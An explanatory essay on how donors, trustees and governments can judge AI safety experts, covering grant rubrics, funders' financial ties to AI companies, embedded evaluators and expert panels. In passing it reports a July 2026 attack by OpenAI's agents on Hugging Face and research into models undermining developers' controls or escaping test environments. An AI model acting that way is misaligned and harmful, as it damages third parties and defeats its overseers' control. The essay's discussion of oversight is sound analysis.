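Funds that never review their grants may repeat their mistakes. The most useful reviews start with predictions written before the money goes out. Longview Philanthropy says its recommendations to donors include quantitative predictions about the main outcomes. If a grantmaker gives an 80% chance to each of 50 independent outcomes, such as a group publishing a paper within two years, about 40 should happen. If only 30 do, the grantmaker is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would do this badly only about once in a thousand times.

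Accurate predictions about a grant would show a donor that the grantmaker understands projects and people, but not that a paper the grant funded made AI safer. Reviews also take staff time, and grantmakers who know their predictions will be scored may prefer projects whose outcomes are easy to predict.

Few donors have the time or access to review a fund themselves, but a third party can do it for them. Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge part of their income, published its first reviews of charity evaluators and funds in November 2023. Its researchers studied how each organisation made decisions and looked at examples of its work, without reassessing every grant, to judge whether donors could reasonably rely on it.

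They reviewed five organisations. They recommended both funds focused on catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and one run by Longview, and split the money in their own fund for such risks equally between the two. They also approved of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and the Animal Welfare Fund. But they decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, because they thought its method gave too little weight to how much good an extra dollar would do.

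Giving What We Can's reviews of funds are a good example of how non-experts can check experts. Someone who can't judge alignment research can still check whether a fund's reasoning is coherent, whether it considers what would happen without its money, and whether it handles conflicts of interest sensibly. Goldman thought novices could often trust experts on such secondary questions even when the main ones were disputed. Donors still have to trust Giving What We Can, but that is easier, partly because it was willing to turn someone down.

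Giving What We Can had its own conflict of interest in reviewing the Long-Term Future Fund, because both belonged to Effective Ventures in 2023. A good process is weak evidence of good grants if nobody can observe the results. A review can also become outdated quickly, as this one did when the fund closed and a different team took over its work.

### The 2025 critique of grantmaking teams

In mid-2025, the director of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that had just run out of money, published a critique of the funders that had turned it down. He argued that grantmaking teams had too many researchers, too few people with political experience, and no proper criteria for comparing applications.

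He looked up the career histories of people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most people fitted one category, but he divided some between two:

| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political advocacy experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
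| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A little political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

That gives 3.8 researchers for every advocate. The ratio depends on how he classified people, but researchers outnumber advocates under any reasonable classification. It would fall to 2.2 if all five close calls counted fully as advocates, and rise to 15 if only the clear cases in the first and last rows counted. He worked from public profiles, could not include anonymous evaluators, and counted some posts that Longview was still filling.

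He also estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and thought this was because grantmakers funded people like themselves. He may be right, but the census can't establish it, because a funder with good reasons to prefer research would probably hire researchers and fund them too. Some grantmakers consulted outside political experts, though he suspected that many were junior staff who happened to know the grantmakers.

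One evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund said in their group that they were not a Washington insider and had mostly deferred to people who were. A donor who had delegated to this evaluator would have been relying on those insiders without knowing who they were or how the evaluator had picked them. Deferring to specialists was probably wiser than guessing, but naming them would have helped the donor judge the choice.

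### The case for written scoring criteria

The critic also complained that the five funders had no written rubric, meaning a list of criteria with a set number of points for each. A rubric guards against grantmakers favouring whatever feels familiar, because they have to decide beforehand what matters and judge every applicant by the same criteria.

He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. In one rubric, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them increase their income. Independent judges scored the less measurable criteria. The organisers published the final ranking, and applicants who lost could see why.

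Open Philanthropy published criteria for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, but said it assessed them holistically. In its rejection letter to the Center for AI Policy, it praised the group's policy ideas but expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", and gave no scores. Longview's letter gave even less detail, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection because it had too many applications to give feedback.

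Each manager at the Long-Term Future Fund gave each proposal one overall score, so any bias a manager had towards research would affect that score. Separate scores for the idea, the team and the likely effect of extra money would at least show where two managers disagreed.

Some funders have since published more about what they want. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for about $10 million in grants, has sections on what it looks for in applicants and applications and on what it won't fund. This helps people decide whether to apply, but it constrains the funder less than publishing weights for each criterion would, because when two criteria conflict, the funder can still decide afterwards which one mattered more.

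Some evidence from other fields supports scoring rules. Since Paul Meehl's work in the 1950s, psychologists have repeatedly found that simple formulas predict outcomes such as academic success at least as well as experts do. Researchers could check those formulas against what happened, but a rubric for AI safety grants would have to rely on someone's judgement of what matters, so it might only lead everyone to make the same mistake.

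### What grantmakers replied

Grantmakers objected that applicants would aim for points instead of impact. For example, if a funder scored advocacy groups on how many meetings they held with congressional staff, groups could arrange hundreds of useless meetings. The critic replied that the funder could also score the quality of meetings, and that restaurants are cleaner because they know what food inspectors check. The restaurant comparison works for tasks where everyone knows what good work looks like, but it is less clear that anyone knows this for AI governance.

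A Long-Term Future Fund manager said that the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately chose managers with different principles. A critic suggested that each manager publish their own criteria. The manager replied that their views were already spread across many forum comments and would be tedious to collect, but leaving them scattered is inconvenient for applicants.

Another manager had once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that reduced the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative judgements. The critic thought that rough numbers were better than none. That would be true if grantmakers could tell a project worth 100 micro-dooms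 from one worth 1, but if they can't, using numbers may make their judgements look better informed than they are.

Grantmakers' time is another obstacle. In an Effective Altruism Forum comment, Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding. He added that when it looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready to start. The critic estimated that a funder giving over $100 million a year to AI governance could spend about $600,000 a year designing and explaining rubrics, or roughly half a percent of its grants. The funder could afford this, but the people who could write a good rubric are mostly the same busy grantmakers.

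### How a rubric can reject the best bet

The strongest argument against rubrics is that they may suppress unusual projects. The ARM Fund compares its approach to venture capital and gives the example of a niche policy proposal that everyone will probably ignore but that might influence a national government.

To see how a rubric could go wrong, suppose it awards one to five points for a project's chance of success, one to five for its value if it succeeds, and adds them up:

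| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Points | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 10 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 6 |
| Unusual | 2% | 1,000 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 20 |

The ordinary project scores higher, even though the unusual one has more than three times the expected value. This happens because the rubric adds two numbers that it should multiply, and because a five-point scale can't express a hundredfold difference in value. A rubric that multiplied the raw estimates would choose the unusual project. But few evaluators can reliably tell a 2% chance of success from a 0.2% chance, and at 0.2% the unusual project's expected value would be only 2.

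Points for track record would create a similar problem. Timaeus had little to show when four of Manifund's regrantors first funded it, and many rubrics would have ranked it below an established group. The critic proposed letting grantmakers overrule the points as long as they explain why. This seems like a sensible compromise because it would still allow unusual bets and would record how often each grantmaker makes them. A fund could later check whether these exceptions did better than the grants that followed the rubric.

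### Friends, colleagues and former employers

All these safeguards are harder to apply when the people who fund, choose and receive grants belong to one small community. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that its approach could leave many decisions to an intellectually insulated group whose members reinforced each other's views. It also said it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

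People also move between the organisations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), Joe Carlsmith described joining the funder in 2019 and later leading the team that investigated how much Open Philanthropy should worry about advanced AI. He then moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, ran Longview's AI programme and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Hedley now heads Guidelight, one of twelve organisations in a forum for independent evaluators of AI.

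A grantmaker who might want a job at a company next year has a reason not to annoy it now, though that doesn't show that anyone acted badly. A recusal rule wouldn't cover this incentive, because the grantmaker doesn't yet have anything to disclose.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage. Kim (2026) pointed out in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that applicants normally have to spot a problem, design a project and persuade the funder that they are the right person to run it. When grantmakers look for founders themselves, they can choose only among people they know or can find. Kim proposes separating these jobs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for project proposals that it publishes and $1,000 for ideas, even if the person who suggests them doesn't want to run the project. It then helps recruit a leader.

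An open search for someone to carry out a plan would let a funder judge the plan before learning whether a grantmaker's friend will do the work. It might also find people no grantmaker has met. It wouldn't help much with projects that depend on one researcher's unusual idea, because the plan is then hard to separate from the person.

### Money that depends on AI companies

The second conflict is financial. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and much of the field's new money will come from AI companies too. Pollard reported that Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. At that price, the 5% of its shares intended for a public benefit fund are worth about $75 billion, and the founders' pledges about $112 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the listing raised over $81 billion, a record.

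Forecasts of the resulting donations are large but uncertain. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected about $40 billion a year, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. These totals cover all causes, not just AI safety.

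A donor that owns shares in AI companies has a financial reason to want them to do well. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of AI shares and is considering funding a campaign for a rule that would slow AI training. If the rule would cut the shares' value by 10%, the campaign's success would cost the foundation $100 million. The foundation may fund the campaign anyway because it cares more about the risk than about the money, but its grantmakers would know what the grant might cost their employer.

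Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This removes the motive of personal profit, but the conflict remains because the charity now holds the shares and can make more grants if their price rises. Only selling the shares would remove the conflict, and many Anthropic employees can't yet sell most of theirs.

AI companies also fund outside safety research directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own training service, to study the safety of models that anyone can download. The research could well be useful, and applicants may propose their own topics. But because the company releases such models itself, researchers who want to show that nobody should release them might hesitate to apply.

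### If AI shares crash

Because many funders rely on AI fortunes, they could also run short of money at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, wrote a list of questions for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. His first question was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and said their own guess would have been higher.

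Having many funders usually protects grantees, but it may not if the funders' wealth depends on the same industry. Ten funders that each had an independent 10% chance of running out of money would almost never all run out together, but if all ten hold AI shares, the chance that they all cut their grants in the same year could be close to 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI, in addition to AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. The collapse of FTX in 2022 did serious damage even though it removed only one large funder. According to *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026), the effective altruism movement is still recovering.

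One commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had slowed down. This is plausible if the crash happens because AI stops improving. But Chen pointed out that a government could also shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's model. Investors and donors would then lose a lot of money while AI remained as dangerous as before.

Funders can protect their grantees by selling enough shares to cover a grant when they promise it. If share prices then double, the funders will have missed out on money they could have used for future grants. Grantees can also keep a reserve and avoid hiring based only on a pledge. Kim warns that no field this young has successfully absorbed such a sudden increase in funding, and that the closest precedents ended badly.

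### Whether funding decides which experts people hear

Some critics think these ties influence which views of AI risk reach the public. Bak-Coleman, who regards predictions that AI will soon destroy humanity as crank claims, describes a system in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, which then fund supposedly independent evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. Williams (2026) writes from the other side of the debate over AI risk, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

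*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the related charge that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract from current harms or get rules that shut out competitors. Alexander points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, now published, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. Most were academics with no company affiliation, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

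The survey is good evidence that concern about AI extends beyond people paid by companies or safety funders. As with other such surveys, the respondents may not be representative, and the results can't show which researchers are invited to testify or receive money to publicise their views. O'Donovan and colleagues found that few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, so the experts who talk about it full time aren't typical.

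The comparison with oil or drug companies has another weakness. Drug companies gain when the researchers they fund call a drug safe. Shareholders in AI companies would presumably also gain from reassurance, yet the experts funded by their donations mostly say that AI is dangerous. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project in which sceptical superforecasters defended their low estimates, which it would have had little reason to do if its aim was to promote alarm.

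Funding could still influence which solutions experts recommend. An expert may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and still find it easier to get a grant for testing models than for campaigning to ban them. The shortage of political advocates in grantmaking teams would have the same effect as the donors' shares, so it would be hard to tell which was responsible. One counterexample is the statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking that the Center for AI Safety published the day before the company's listing. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, the statement now has over 1,000 signatories, but one outspoken nonprofit doesn't show how many others kept quiet. A donor who relies on a funded expert's risk estimate should therefore be more cautious about that expert's proposed solutions, and could ask someone with no grants or shares at stake which options are missing.

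## Trustees and governments that rely on outside AI assessors

Donors who doubt one expert can ask another, but company trustees and government officials have less choice because much of the evidence about the newest AI models never leaves the companies that build them. A legislator can't hire someone to test a model that only OpenAI's staff can use, for example. Trustees and officials have to rely on what the company reports and on any outside assessors it lets in.

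### What company boards can demand

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has formal authority but little technical knowledge. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust had five members, who owned no shares in the company and would elect their own successors. The trust can elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the number it elects was designed to grow to a majority of the board. Three of the first trustees ran charities, and one ran the think tank RAND. The fifth, Paul Christiano, was the only alignment researcher, and he left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

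Under those terms, the trustees can't order Anthropic to cancel a release. They can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that is a slow and drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model. They are entitled to advance notice of some major corporate changes, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy required managers to share their report on a model's dangerous abilities with the board and the trust before going ahead. The trustees would then rely on an assessment by the people they are supposed to oversee.

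OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has more direct power. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed that the committee could require safety measures or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning. The other members at the time were a technology executive, a retired general and a corporate lawyer, who could defer to Kolter on technical questions. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so the committee has the same kind of conflict of interest as funders who hold AI shares.

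The committee would struggle to use its power to halt a release if managers were its only source of information, because its members would have to overrule people who know far more than they do. Outside assessors could give them grounds to do so. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, describes an agreement under which the committee will receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

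### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. Testing the finished model could not have prevented the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, since the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside assessors access similar to an employee's.

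Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The terms vary a lot, as two of the agreements show:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
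|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Payment from the company | None, apart from free use of its models | None, apart from computing power, equipment and desks |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team has | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks, from early December |
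| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |

Neither company can veto a report. Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but Anthropic itself decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI can also ask for publication to be delayed. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the kind of model that worries Apollo most.

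Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the team must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

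Sydney Von Arx, who founded another AI safety research group, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots and that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Unlike the other three organisations' findings, Goodfire's are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. A committee member who hears that four independent organisations are assessing OpenAI should ask what each is assessing, and for whom. METR's first task, for example, covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error), so a reassuring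 report wouldn't show that other runs were safe.

### What METR could tell outsiders

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much non-experts can learn from an assessor with good access. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

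Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered, and list what it could and couldn't discuss. Trustees or officials who read only the public version therefore have to take much of the case on trust. Hardwig would say this can be rational if they have good reason to think METR saw good evidence. But they can't follow Goldman's advice to watch a rival expert attack that evidence.

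The access revealed something outsiders could not have found themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but many readers would have imagined a much lower number.

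An assessor can also agree with a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It thought Anthropic's own case was inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July.

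A trustee who had asked only whether METR agreed that the risk was low would have heard "yes" both times. The trustee would have learned more by asking whether METR would have reached the same conclusion from Anthropic's evidence alone, and whether the company had missed any warning signs.

### Whether the assessors are independent

A company that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one. Suppose five honest assessors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If trustees pick one at random, the model has a 20% chance of being cleared. If the company can tell from past work which assessors would clear the model, and picks one of them, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that experts were concerned about companies choosing their own reviewers. It also reported that Anthropic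 and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the assessors work.

METR has some protection against financial pressure. It accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But assessors, like grantmakers, work in a small field. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

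Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's power to revoke that authority is the main weakness in its comparison of METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank examiners work for an agency with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them after a critical report.

METR's later criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, which one would expect whether the risk was low or METR was too friendly. A METR report that the risk was too high to go ahead, at a time when stopping would cost Anthropic billions, would be much stronger evidence of its independence.

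Even a fully independent assessor needs something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An accountant can check a company's profits against accounting rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Assessors therefore have to use their own judgement, which a trustee can't easily check.

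### Scientific panels that advise governments

Governments also get advice from expert summaries of published research. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the UK's AI summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads its writers, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

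The report describes disagreements without settling them and recommends no policies. The 2025 edition explained that some experts find losing control of AI implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Seeing this range of views keeps officials from assuming that the last expert they met speaks for the field. The report doesn't show how many experts hold each view or which have the better record, so officials who want numbers still have to look at surveys and forecasting studies.

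The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments more control over who the experts are. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. Members serve three-year terms as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can come from the same country or employer, and the selection must balance regions and sexes.

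A panel chosen this way probably contains fewer specialists in catastrophic risk than one chosen purely for expertise in it. But its members are less likely to have worked together and read the same papers, so they may make fewer of the same mistakes. The panel's mandate is to produce an annual summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The mandate doesn't require members to vote or state probabilities. If 40 people with very different views have to agree on one text, they could easily settle for vague wording, which would hide disagreements that officials need to know about.

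Both panels work mainly from published research and can't examine a company's unreleased models. Embedded assessors can, but only at the companies that admit them. A government that wants to know about the field as a whole and about a particular model therefore needs both panels and embedded assessors.

### Auditors and government evaluators

The White House wants companies to hire their own auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The deadlines implement a voluntary agreement from September, so the government has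 little power over a company that hires a weak auditor.

A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, giving the government its own source of information. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), it would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

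With government evaluators, a company could no longer choose lenient assessors or throw out critical ones. But the government would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as METR and the companies, probably at lower pay, and a president who wanted faster AI development could appoint people who agreed. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. Its suggestions may be useful, but Anthropic would be one of the companies being evaluated.

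### Comparing, dismissing and checking assessors

The arrangements differ in how easily a non-expert can compare assessments or get rid of a bad assessor:

| Non-expert | Can they compare rival assessments? | Can they dismiss the assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Yes, Anthropic's own reports with METR's reviews | Only indirectly, by replacing directors |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Partly, because its assessors mostly study different questions | Only by pressing OpenAI, which signs the agreements |
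| Governments reading the two panels' reports | Yes, on published research | Only by choosing new nominees or waiting for UN terms to end |
| White House officials | Only if the auditors use similar methods | No, because the companies hire them |
| Congress, if the SAFE AI Act passed | Yes, the evaluators' findings with the company's | Yes, by changing the law or the budget |

Assessors are easiest to compare when they answer the same question. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. One solution is for a single team to examine several companies in the same way, as METR did with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect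 trade secrets but make these comparisons harder.

Trustees and governments are unlikely to find out whether an assessor was right about the chance of a catastrophe. But like grantmakers, they can ask in advance for smaller predictions that they can check later, such as the chance that a model will break out of a test environment within a year.

Redactions make later checks harder, because outsiders can't compare the redacted evidence with what happened. OpenAI's committee will at least have Transluce's complete findings on file. Companies could agree to release the redacted evidence after two or three years, when it would be less useful to competitors.

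### Informing a decision and making it

Most of these experts only inform decisions. METR can report that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from releasing it. A regulator with the power to block models would make the decision, and its staff would need enough technical knowledge to do so.

The democratic objection is that knowing more than other people doesn't give someone the right to decide for them. The philosopher David Estlund made this argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). A doctor may know what a patient should eat, for example, but has no right to impose that diet. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that choices about nuclear strategy are partly moral, and that technical experts have no special skill at moral judgement. The same applies to AI, where experts and the public seem to weigh risks and benefits differently.

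One reply is that voters' mistakes also harm people who never agreed to them. Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions, which uninformed voters may not provide. A more modest reply is that democracies already let experts make many decisions. Drug regulators keep unsafe medicines off the market and central banks set interest rates, but elected politicians give these bodies their powers and can take those powers away. Company executives now decide whether to release most AI models. Giving that decision to a public regulator would increase voters' influence over it, even if experts ran the regulator.

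The modest reply is persuasive when politicians set a clear goal and can see whether the experts meet it. A central bank, for example, may have a 2% inflation target, and everyone can look up the inflation rate. But a law that told a regulator to block "dangerous" models would leave the experts to decide how much danger is too much. Congress could instead set a limit, such as a 1% chance of a million deaths, and ask experts only whether a model exceeds it.

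Even if Congress sets the limit, the choice of experts could decide the outcome. Regulators drawn from the sceptics and the worriers in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate would probably disagree about whether the risk exceeds many of the limits Congress might choose. Elected officials would therefore have to answer for their appointments as well as the limit.

A law could also divide the decision between experts and an elected official. The experts might have the power to pause a release for 60 days, after which the official would have to extend or lift the pause and publish the reasons. An unnecessary pause would delay the release by two months. If the official allowed the release against the experts' advice, voters would know who was responsible.
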